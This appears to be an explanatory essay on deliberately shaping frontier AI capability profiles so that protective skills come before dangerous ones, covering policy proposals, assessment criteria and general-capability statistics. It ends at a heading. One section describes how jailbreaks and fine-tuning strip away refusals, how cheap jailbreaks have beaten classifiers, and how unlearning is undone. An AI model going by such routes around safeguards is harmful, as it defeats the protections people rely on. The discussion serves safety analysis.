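# Shaping what frontier AI models are good at so that safety-relevant skills come first

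## What a capability profile is and why some want to shape it

A capability profile describes how strong an AI model is at each of many skills, relative to its overall level. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program, solve mathematical problems and operate software. Their skills advance at different speeds, and some researchers want developers to make deliberate use of this. They propose models that become strong early at work that lowers the risks from AI, such as mathematical proof, checking software, forecasting and AI safety research, but stay weak for as long as possible at persuasion, long unsupervised work and knowledge useful for weapons. The plan works only if the useful skills can improve to some degree without the dangerous ones, and if having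 the useful ones first brings some benefit.

### Two models with the same average

Imagine two models that a tester scores from 0 to 100 on six skills.

| Skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 85 | 50 |
| Checking other systems' code | 80 | 45 |
| Forecasting | 75 | 40 |
| Persuasion | 40 | 75 |
| Long unsupervised tasks | 45 | 80 |
| Weapons-relevant biology | 35 | 70 |

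A and B both average 60, so they tie in a ranking by average score, but almost anyone worried about misuse would rather see A on the market. Subtracting a model's average from each of its scores gives its profile. A is 25 points above its average in proof and 25 below it in weapons-relevant biology. A third model that scored ten points higher than A in every row would have the same profile but be more dangerous in absolute terms, which is easy to overlook when comparing only profiles.

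Even the average depends on what the tester chooses to ask. If half the questions concern proof and the other five skills share the rest equally, A scores 70 and B scores 56, though neither model has changed. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *SkillEval* (2026) argues that a single benchmark average hides differences between skills and shifts with the difficulty of the questions. Its remedy, taken from educational testing, starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each question. A second table, the Q-matrix, records which skills each question requires. A neural network uses both tables to estimate a score for each model on each skill. These estimates can be no better than the Q-matrix. If a question labelled "biology" mostly tests careful reading, the biology score is partly a reading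 score.

Exam-style questions also leave out much of what a model does at work. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) compares 15 models on seven foundational skills and on seven aspects of carrying out a task, such as keeping track of the situation and recovering from errors. The two sets of scores rank the models differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" and warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real conditions.

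Models with uneven capabilities can still share the same strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight broad abilities for several AI systems and finds profiles of much the same shape at different heights. Language, social cognition and memory for facts are among the strongest abilities, action planning is among the weakest, and the order is largely the same across systems. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find existing models with differently shaped profiles, and it fits the evidence for a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most differences between models. But few developers have aimed for different shapes, so we can't tell from existing products what a developer who tried could achieve.

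### Where in training a skill comes from

Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean text and other data. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training makes the base model usable. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from a program that checks each answer. The second method, called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits mathematics and code. Finally, the developer connects the model to tools, memory and filters, and releases the resulting system.

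Developers can strengthen or weaken a skill at each stage. Before pretraining, a developer can add or remove documents on a subject. During pretraining, it can try to confine a subject to one part of the network. *DETER* (2026) describes two such methods, gradient routing and selective gradient masking, which let the target material change only designated parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that the developer can later delete. In post-training, the developer chooses which tasks to train the model on. It can also attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. After that, it can grant or withhold tools.

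Researchers disagree about how much the later stages of training can accomplish. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, define "capability shaping" as selectively reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones, and they want it done in pretraining. They think post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and that those abilities are extremely hard to remove. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. The two positions can be reconciled, because practice in post-training can make a faint ability dependable, while withholding that practice leaves the ability faint but still present. Anthropic withheld practice in this way when it left cyber tasks out of the later training of Claude Opus 5. Post-training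 is therefore the obvious place to strengthen a skill, but a developer who wants to remove one has better reason to start with the pretraining data.

Any of these interventions needs a measurement afterwards, and a test score shows only what the model did with a given prompt and set of tools. Elicitation is the effort to find out the most a model can do, through better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning. Testers often use a helpful-only version, without refusal training or safeguards, because a refusal can otherwise look like a lack of ability. When elicitation is weak, people miss some of the benefit of a skill such as forecasting, and in weapons-relevant biology they believe a model is harmless when nobody has tried very hard to show otherwise.

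### Lacking a skill, refusing to use it, and blocking it

Suppose an anonymous user asks three models for laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen and gets nothing useful from any of them. The first model cannot produce the instructions because its developer kept the relevant material out of the training data. The second could, but post-training has taught it to decline. The third would answer, but a separate classifier blocks the reply unless the account belongs to a vetted researcher. The first case concerns capability (what a model can do), the second propensity (what it tends to do), and the third access (what a given user is allowed to get from it).

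The three models look the same to a user until someone tries to get around their limits. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, may work on the second model, and anyone who has its weights (the learned parameters) can fine-tune the refusals away. A classifier protects the third model only while the developer runs the model on its own machines, and Rathi and Radford point to jailbreaks that need few resources and have beaten classifiers too. The developer could also remove the classifier through a change of policy, without any attack. An attacker can get the least from the first model, but someone with the right data and enough computing power could still teach it what it lacks. Unlearning falls between the first and second cases, because the models it produces seem to lack the knowledge, but a few steps of hostile fine-tuning bring it back, according to Rathi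 and Radford's account of earlier experiments.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI draws a similar line. Developers who follow it are expected to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP reports that the Code lists offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias as propensities. Affordances are broader than access because they also include things like the tools a model can use.

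Proposals to shape a capability profile concern what a model can do. Restricting access can have a similar effect for a while, as when a company lets defenders use a skill months before everyone else, but the head start lasts only as long as the restriction. Capability alone is also not enough, because a protective skill helps nobody if the model declines to use it or if the people who need it cannot get an account.

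### Why the order might matter

The idea behind this is "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that societies should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. According to Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, people usually invoke the idea to argue for speeding up technology that reduces risk and slowing down technology that increases it. For AI, the argument rests on the fact that protection takes time. Once a model can design a better screening system for DNA orders, people still have to build the system, test it and persuade suppliers to install it. If the useful skill arrives a year before the dangerous one, they have up to a year for that work.

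A hypothetical timeline shows how a one-year lead can shrink. A model good enough to design the screening system comes out on 1 January 2027, and one good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen is due on 1 January 2028. Suppliers need three months to decide and eight to build, so they finish on 1 December, with a month to spare. If a rival company releases the dangerous skill on 1 June 2027, the suppliers have had only two of the eight months they needed for building, and the first company's restraint for the rest of the year makes no difference. If the rival holds back but the suppliers ignore the new tool until November, they again get two months. The useful lead therefore runs from the first serious use of the protective skill to the first release of the dangerous one by anybody. Whether two months are worth having depends on the defence. If only a quarter of suppliers screen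 orders, an attacker may simply go to the others, but if a quarter of the software flaws in a hospital system are repaired, those repairs last.

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to very capable AI, makes the general case in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). When AI progresses quickly, capabilities can change substantially within a few months, so speeding up a protective skill even slightly might make it arrive before its dangerous counterpart instead of after. The paper's recommendations include curating datasets and task evaluations, improving post-training and tooling, and giving the chosen uses a larger share of computing power. It also recommends reducing barriers to adoption, which in the example would shorten the three months the suppliers spend deciding.

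Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes how such leads disappear. The market would have built the same tool anyway, investors move elsewhere once someone else has paid, or later automation makes the early work trivial to repeat. Speeding up a tool can still be worthwhile if it arrives at a critical moment or its benefits compound, and the best candidates are tools for which the market pays little. The invented dates illustrate why Forethought prefers speeding up useful skills to slowing down dangerous ones. One developer can deliver a useful skill early without asking permission, but if it holds back a dangerous one, others may develop it instead.

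Speeding up one application of AI may also speed up AI as a whole, so that dangerous skills arrive sooner too. Forethought thinks this effect would be very small for something like negotiation software. But it acknowledges that automating research in one field may speed up research in others, and in those cases it would weigh the benefit of having a tool early against the benefit of advanced AI arriving later. Automating alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is one of the cases where the wider speedup is a larger concern.

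### A proposal for international projects

William MacAskill, a philosopher and senior research fellow at Forethought, applies the argument to international policy in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which Forethought dates to 26 January 2026. The note responds to plans for a joint project of governments that would take over all frontier AI development, often defined as any training run above a certain amount of computation. MacAskill objects that such a monopoly would stop the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. He proposes that governments limit capabilities that pose major risks, such as the ability to give instructions for bioweapons; permit those that are generally beneficial, such as cancer screening; and encourage those that help society deal with risks from other capabilities, such as forecasting.

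He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research and development, which includes machine-learning research and engineering as well as chip design. Once AI can fully automate that work, he expects progress to become extremely fast. Developers would then move quickly from systems that people can easily control to systems that they perhaps cannot. Other upheavals would leave little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. He would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed the computation threshold and also aim at automating AI research or developing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

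MacAskill sketches two ways to enforce this. Companies might need permission for any run above the threshold, and receive it if they are trusted, accept oversight and promise not to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Or the law might require no permission but forbid large models that do meaningfully improve it, which he considers riskier. Because such runs are expensive, only a handful of companies would fall under either rule, and inspectors could audit capabilities during training or work inside the companies. Violators would risk heavy penalties even though they could make good money from permitted AI. MacAskill does not think the law needs an exact list of forbidden capabilities, and compares the case with financial fraud, which is illegal although no statute can describe every form of it. This comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because courts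 can order repayment after a fraud, whereas a model with a forbidden skill is easy to copy once it exists.

The capabilities he would encourage include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help in finding trades and treaties that benefit all parties, and rapid education for decision-makers. He suggests calling these "artificial wisdom" and wants AI to far surpass humans in them, as it already does in chess and Go, before more general or more dangerous systems exist. Governments could pay for this with grants and prizes, build the tools themselves, or promise in advance to buy access to any AI that reaches a stated level, perhaps on a benchmark.

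MacAskill claims four advantages over a blanket ban. Decision-makers with such tools could keep up with fast change for longer. Companies would object less, since they could still do profitable frontier work outside the project. Countries outside it would share in the benefits and have less reason to race. And some capabilities, such as software that finds mutually beneficial treaties, are good for a country even when a rival has them. His proposal differs most sharply from a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. MacAskill would also let companies keep building new and stronger systems, as long as the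 improvements were not in dangerous capabilities.

He also names two ways the scheme could fail. The rules might miss a dangerous capability, or third parties might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for instance by fine-tuning. He admits that either problem could prove too hard to solve, though he thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify a slightly higher risk from dangerous AI. He describes the note as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, and he does not plan to pursue this line of research further. The summary in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that he is uncertain whether the idea is technically feasible.

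That uncertainty matters most, because the note contains no measurements of how far AI research skill can lag behind other skills. In a comment on the note, a reader doubts that anyone could clearly separate AI that automates AI research from other AI. Much of machine-learning engineering is programming, which companies sell and the scheme would presumably permit. Alignment research is even harder to classify. MacAskill does not include it among the skills he would encourage, although Forethought had listed automating it among the most promising applications ten months earlier. A system that can run experiments on making models safer could also run many of the experiments that make them more capable, so an inspector applying MacAskill's rule would have to decide whether to promote or prohibit it.

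## Deciding which capabilities reduce risk

Most skills of an AI model can both protect and harm, so an assessor needs sharper tests than whether a skill is useful or dangerous. Three works offer some. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) treats technologies as a portfolio in which some reduce the risks of others. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worry that work intended to make AI safer may also make it more capable in general. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds tests of timing and a warning about who might gain power. An assessor can use these tests to build a procedure for classifying a model's skills, though none of the three works sets out a full one.

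The assessor starts by writing down which danger the skill should reduce, how it would do so and who would use it. The skill has to be narrow enough to classify, such as "designing software that screens DNA orders, for the companies that sell DNA" rather than "biology". Hendrycks and Mazeika describe how a skill reduces risk with a formula from safety engineering, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use milder chemicals (less hazard), stand far from towns (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Repairing software flaws also reduces vulnerability. An assessor who can't say which factor a skill would change is probably only hoping that it will help.

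### Five questions

One question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the skill. Sandbrink and colleagues look for technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. Their co-author Sandberg gives carbon capture, car seat belts and clean energy as examples in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that builds partly on the paper. Each side's gain should be measured against what it can already do. A novice with nobody to ask gains more from a model's laboratory advice than a virologist surrounded by experienced colleagues, even if the virologist uses it every day.

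*Would the skill arrive soon anyway?* Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. An obviously profitable application may be sped up by only weeks or a few months, while one that is hard to envision or that few people will pay for may be sped up by many months or even years. The assessor can use this to judge how much anyone can achieve by pushing or withholding a skill, but not whether the skill is good or bad.

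Improving a safety-relevant skill may also raise general capability, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "capabilities externality". General capability includes accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They regard its effect on safety as mixed, because a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage. They therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety goal and general capability. Suppose ordinary progress adds one point on a safety test for every point of general capability. A method that adds eight points to both only keeps up with this trend, while one that adds five points of safety and one of general capability is four points ahead of it.

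One example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model learned from. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. Researchers would need to measure separately whether language models' safety-relevant skills can be improved as independently of their general capabilities.

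*Can people use the skill before the danger arrives?* The DNA suppliers in the earlier example had a useful tool but still lost most of their lead. Sandberg, drawing on the literature on "technological fixes", says a technical remedy tends to work when it acts directly on the cause of the problem, people can judge its effect by criteria that few dispute, and it improves an existing technical core. Even then, users may not cooperate. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed them for years and that somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

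It helps to check each skill against misuse, misalignment and concentration of power, because a skill may reduce one of these risks and worsen another. Misuse means that a person does harm with a model. Misalignment means that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain or keep control over everyone else. Forethought would like AI to help governments negotiate and verify treaties, but it warns that some coordination tools could entrench small cliques. Tools for making binding commitments could also set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them.

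The assessor can use the answers about attackers, timing and the three dangers to decide whether a skill should come early. They can then use the answers about the market and general capability to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of an intervention.

### Five capabilities compared

A formal proof is written precisely enough for a computer program to check every step. Forecasting here means giving probabilities for future events. Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do. Laboratory troubleshooting in virology is working out why an experiment with a virus has failed.

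| Capability | Who gains more? | Soon anyway? | Raises general capability? | Usable before the danger? | Holds for all three dangers? | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Defenders, if the proof concerns software people rely on | Mathematics, yes; proofs about software, later | Probably, through practice in reasoning | Only where someone has specified what the software must do | Mostly | Advance, starting with software |
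| Forecasting | Whoever has access and acts on it | In finance, yes; for public policy, less surely | Broad knowledge does; calibration less | Yes, once users trust its record | Weakest on concentration of power | Advance and share widely |
| Vulnerability discovery | Whoever searches and acts first | Yes, alongside programming | Hard to separate from programming | Where owners can repair quickly | No, unless access is limited | Let defenders use it first |
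| Persuasion | The persuader, honest or not | Yes, because sellers want it | Partly the other way round: fluency and knowledge aid persuasion | It answers few dangers directly | No, weak on all three | Hold back |
| Virology troubleshooting | Novice attackers, relative to what they have now | Partly, with general biology | Probably little | Slowly, because vaccines need testing and production | No, worst on misuse | Keep out of general release; vetted laboratories only |

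These are judgements about how each skill works, and measurements could overturn several of them. Formal proof does well mainly because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. A small program checks the proof, so even a model with hidden aims can contribute if people have correctly stated what they want proved. That is a significant condition, because hospital software proved never to delete a patient's record could still show it to the wrong person. Skill at proving pure mathematics reduces risk only if it carries over to software.

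Forecasting affects risk less directly, since a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Forethought also expects that forecasting systems with strong track records could give rival parties a shared view of the future, if people trusted them enough. Building that trust takes time. If the questions people care about take a year to resolve, a system will have no track record on them for the first year, and people will have to judge it by its forecasts on shorter-term questions until then.

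Training a model to persuade people is risky, even though doctors and teachers persuade too. A model trained only to change minds is rewarded whether or not the new belief is true, and the people it talks to can't defend themselves by owning a persuasive model of their own. Hendrycks and Mazeika list, among other hazards, a decline in people's reasoning under a flood of misinformation or highly persuasive, manipulative AI. A developer who wants to help doctors could instead reward clear explanation, scored by what patients understand afterwards.

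A model's usefulness to researchers is least reassuring in virology. Vaccine laboratories may consult the model thousands of times for every malicious request, but a single successful attack could outweigh all the time they save. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their risk formula by dividing by the ability to cope, so a harm counts for far more when recovery is impossible, a difference that averaging benefits over users would miss.

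### When the answers conflict

Formal proof has a clear defensive benefit, but training for it would probably improve general reasoning too. Hendrycks and Mazeika would be wary of that. When researchers want to advance reasoning or truth-finding for the sake of safety, they reply that many neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that the rest of the field will improve general capabilities anyway. Forethought is more tolerant of spillover. In a footnote, it prefers training targets that spill over less to other tasks, but adds that some spillover does not rule out a relative gain on the chosen task.

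Forethought's position fits a skill such as proof better than a demand for no spillover, which would exclude nearly everything that involves thinking. The developer should still try several training sets, measure how each affects software verification and general tests, and choose the one with the best trade-off. If practice on competition mathematics added six points to verification and six to general reasoning, while practice on proofs about real programs added five and two, the second set would give up one point of verification to avoid four points of spillover. A company at the frontier also can't rely on the argument that others will advance general capability anyway, because it is one of the companies advancing it.

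Splitting a skill into parts can sometimes remove the conflict between improving safety and limiting general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Greater accuracy is greater general capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty. Forecasting can be divided in the same way. A developer can teach a model to report its uncertainty properly without teaching it much new about the world. However, a perfectly calibrated model that knows little will produce forecasts too vague to act on, so at some point improving its forecasts requires giving it more knowledge, which also increases its general capability.

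Forecasting also raises a disagreement about indirect benefits. Sandberg thinks protective technologies are easiest to judge when their effects are mainly direct, and hardest when they are general-purpose, with both good and bad uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to requiring a direct link between a piece of work and a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many causes, including weak safety culture and poor judgement among leaders. Both points are sound, since an indirect benefit can be large and still be hard to foresee. Favouring forecasting for its indirect benefits is reasonable as long as the assessor names the institution that would use the forecasts and later checks whether any decision changed.

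Developers who want to hold back a model's persuasive skill face strong demand for it. Sandberg concludes from past attempts to ban technologies that restraint tends to work when the necessary equipment is large, costly and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one authority decides. It tends to fail when the technology is easy to copy, the rewards are high and many parties are involved. Training a frontier model is costly and visible, but adding some persuasive skill to an existing model may be neither. Holding back persuasion may therefore amount to not training for it deliberately and monitoring whether it improves anyway. Restraint is easier for a company to sustain with virology troubleshooting, which has fewer customers.

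Limiting access to a model can reduce one danger while increasing another. If only ten approved organisations may use a model to find vulnerabilities, criminals will find it harder to misuse, but those ten will learn about everyone else's weaknesses. The assessor could require them to report each flaw to whoever can repair it, and admit more defenders as soon as repairs are under way. There is no formula for how much extra concentration of power to accept for a given reduction in misuse. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way to generate options that then need broader consideration, which is a good reason not to combine the five answers into a score. The possibility of an irreversible catastrophe should block general release even if the other answers are favourable. For lesser conflicts, the assessor can try a narrower skill or narrower access, and recommend against developing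 the skill if neither helps.

### Who holds the model

Critics can fairly object that these verdicts depend as much on who uses a skill as on the skill itself. A software company and a criminal can use the same model to search the same code for vulnerabilities. *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers whether some technologies might work only when used for defence. Formal proof comes fairly close, since an attacker has little use for proof that a program is secure. Vulnerability discovery does not, even if it is labelled defensive, because it also helps attackers.

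Whether a skill reduces risk depends partly on who is likely to have it, so a classification should consider both. The likely holders include a company's intended customers and anyone who could plausibly obtain the model through theft or a careless release. If a skill reduces risk only in the hands of the intended customers, the benefit depends on controlling access to the model. Skills still differ in how much risk they pose if a model leaks. A leaked model that is unusually strong at proof should worry people less than an equally capable one that is unusually strong at virology.

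### How strong the skill is

A skill can also change from harmful to protective, or back, as it improves. Vulnerability discovery is an example. In a simple case, a program has 20 flaws, and its owner and an attacker each search it with a model that finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The owner repairs every flaw its model finds before the attacker strikes, so the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the owner missed. If the searches are independent, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰.

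When both models find 1 per cent of the flaws, the attacker succeeds 18 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 85 per cent when both find 10 per cent of the flaws, and to above 99 per cent when both find half. It then falls to 18 per cent when both find 99 per cent of the flaws, and to 2 per cent when both find 99.9. Better models help the attacker at first and the owner later. These numbers are only illustrative, because real searches would overlap, which favours the owner, and real repairs take time, which favours the attacker. But they show why a head start matters most at intermediate levels of capability. If the owner's model finds 90 per cent of the flaws while the attacker's still finds 10, the attacker succeeds 18 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when both models find 90.

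A verdict therefore needs to specify a capability level and a review date. People can misjudge even existing work. Sandberg recounts how Soviet officials in the 1960s saw no significant military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help develop the stealth bomber. In Sandberg's view, prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Troubleshooting experiments with viruses meets the first condition but general reasoning does not, and no one can count on AI to keep spreading slowly.

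### Who does the labelling

Developers have a financial interest in which capabilities count as reducing risk. A company can describe improvements it wanted to make anyway as safety work, calling a better programming model cyber defence or a better assistant alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika saw this problem in training on human preferences, which researchers often call "human values". Users prefer smarter models, so satisfying their preferences can amount to raising general intelligence.

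Their two measurements are a partial remedy. If a developer publishes the gain in the protective skill beside the change in general capability, outsiders can see whether the skill improved more than the general trend would predict. They also need to know what the developer would have done without the safety argument, which is harder to find out. A reasonable rule would give credit only for choices that go beyond ordinary commercial practice, such as repairing software for organisations that can't pay or leaving a profitable skill out of training. Nielsen (2024) goes further, wanting society to align its institutions, above all the market, with differential technological development. Companies would then earn more from protective work, and how they describe their work would matter less.

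Even honest developers can mistake a harmful skill for a protective one, and the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of developers. Sandberg describes this problem as the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when any one party can take a step that affects everybody. If 20 developers independently judge a harmful skill, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. Sandberg also sees a benefit, because a truly protective project needs only one willing supporter. But an assessor doesn't know beforehand whether the skill is harmful or protective. A developer who is alone in calling a skill protective therefore has reason to share its evidence and hear the others' objections before training for it.

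## How closely capabilities rise together

Training a model to write better proofs will probably also make it better at programming, and perhaps at reading virology papers. The case for shaping a model's capability profile depends on how large these side effects are. Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models, and a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Fewer studies are experiments that change the training data and measure what else improves. These experiments show more room for improving capabilities selectively than the comparisons seem to.

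### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose four models take a test in mathematics and a test in programming.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Average | Mathematics minus programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| S | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Researchers usually rescale the tests first to give them the same mean and spread. Here the best weights are equal, so the first principal component is the average of the two scores. It accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, the total spread in the table, and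 the difference between the two scores accounts for the other 20 per cent.

If *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. At a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75 per cent for twelve tests but 87 per cent for two, so a short list of tests makes models look more one-dimensional than a long one. Factor analysis, a related method, separates what several tests have in common from what is specific to each. Researchers speak of a general capability factor when either method finds one dominant dimension on which every test has a positive weight.

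### How strong the factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and removed near-copies to leave 591. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, whereas correlations between tests of human cognitive ability typically average 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in scores. The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge. All the tests used text and many came from the same exam collection, so a more varied set would probably have produced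 a weaker general factor.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose by about the same amount with each doubling of training computation. Their formula also allows the rate at which computation raises each component to differ between families. A family trained heavily on code can therefore improve unusually fast at programming, even if the first component still accounts for most of the variance across all the models.

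The factor is just as strong among recent models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models count more than once. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models, but its scores come from the same leaderboard, so it adds little independent support.

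Part of the correlation between capabilities reflects progress over time. Ten-year-olds read and run better than five-year-olds, but this is little evidence that reading helps anyone run. When Zhu subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date, the general factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for model size instead, using older open models and 19 reasoning tasks. The mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns concludes that what earlier studies called ability was partly model size. Even so, a correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the one found among human test-takers.

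It is less clear whether the factor is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) followed four benchmarks over time. The first component peaked at 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024, then dropped to 64 per cent once developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. But Krakauer acknowledges that the last period includes only four models, and Zhu's much larger snapshot shows no such drop.

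Narrower factors can also exist alongside a strong general one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 open models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. Some post-training practices also raised scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others, which couldn't happen if only general capability could change.

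### Epoch's index and the second dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turns the general factor into a single running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues developed the method, which borrows from educational testing, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), and Epoch fits all the values together so that the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and steepness 0.2, a model with ability 130 should score 12 per cent, one at 140 should score 50, and one at 150 should score 88. Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according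 to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability.

A single number works well because models rank similarly across benchmarks. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts models' ranking in programming almost as well as their ranking on another mathematics test. Epoch cautions that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations, for the reason Zhu's adjustment illustrates.

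Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) leaves out. In the data behind the ECI, which include tests of vision and computer use, the first component, general capability, captured only about half the variance. The second component was borderline significant. It gave positive weight to long tasks on a computer and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it all came from Anthropic. GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Epoch estimated many missing scores, so the exact weights are not very reliable, but they match Anthropic's known focus on programming agents.

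This is modestly encouraging for anyone who wants a model with strong mathematics and little autonomy, since the two fall on opposite sides of the second dimension. But the difference is relative to a model's overall level. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini appear near each other on the list of least Claude-like models, yet GPT-5 was far better at long computer tasks.

### How unusual a lopsided model would be

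A simple equation shows what a strong general factor implies for a single skill:

*s* = λ*g* + √(1 − λ²)*u*

Here *s* is a model's level in the skill, *g* is its general capability and *u* is the part specific to that skill. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average model, and *g* and *u* are independent. The loading λ is the correlation between the skill and general capability. The square root keeps *s* on the same scale as the others, because a share λ² of its variance comes from *g* and the remaining 1 − λ² from *u*.

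If a model is 2 standard deviations above average overall, and a weapons-relevant skill has a loading of 0.9, the model's expected level in that skill is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. For the model to be only average at the skill, the specific part, √0.19 × *u*, must cancel this out, so *u* must be −1.8/√0.19, or about −4.1. If *u* follows a bell curve, roughly one such model in 55,000 would be average or worse at the skill.

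The answer changes quickly with the loading. The mean loading in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.64.

| Loading λ | Expected skill when *g* = 2 | *u* needed to be average | How often that happens by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.80 | −4.1 | 1 in 55,000 |
| 0.81 | 1.62 | −2.8 | 1 in 350 |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | −1.7 | 1 in 21 |

The meaning of "average" also changes with the group of models the researcher chooses, and an average model of 2026 may already contain enough knowledge to help somebody do harm.

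### Why the correlation sets no limit

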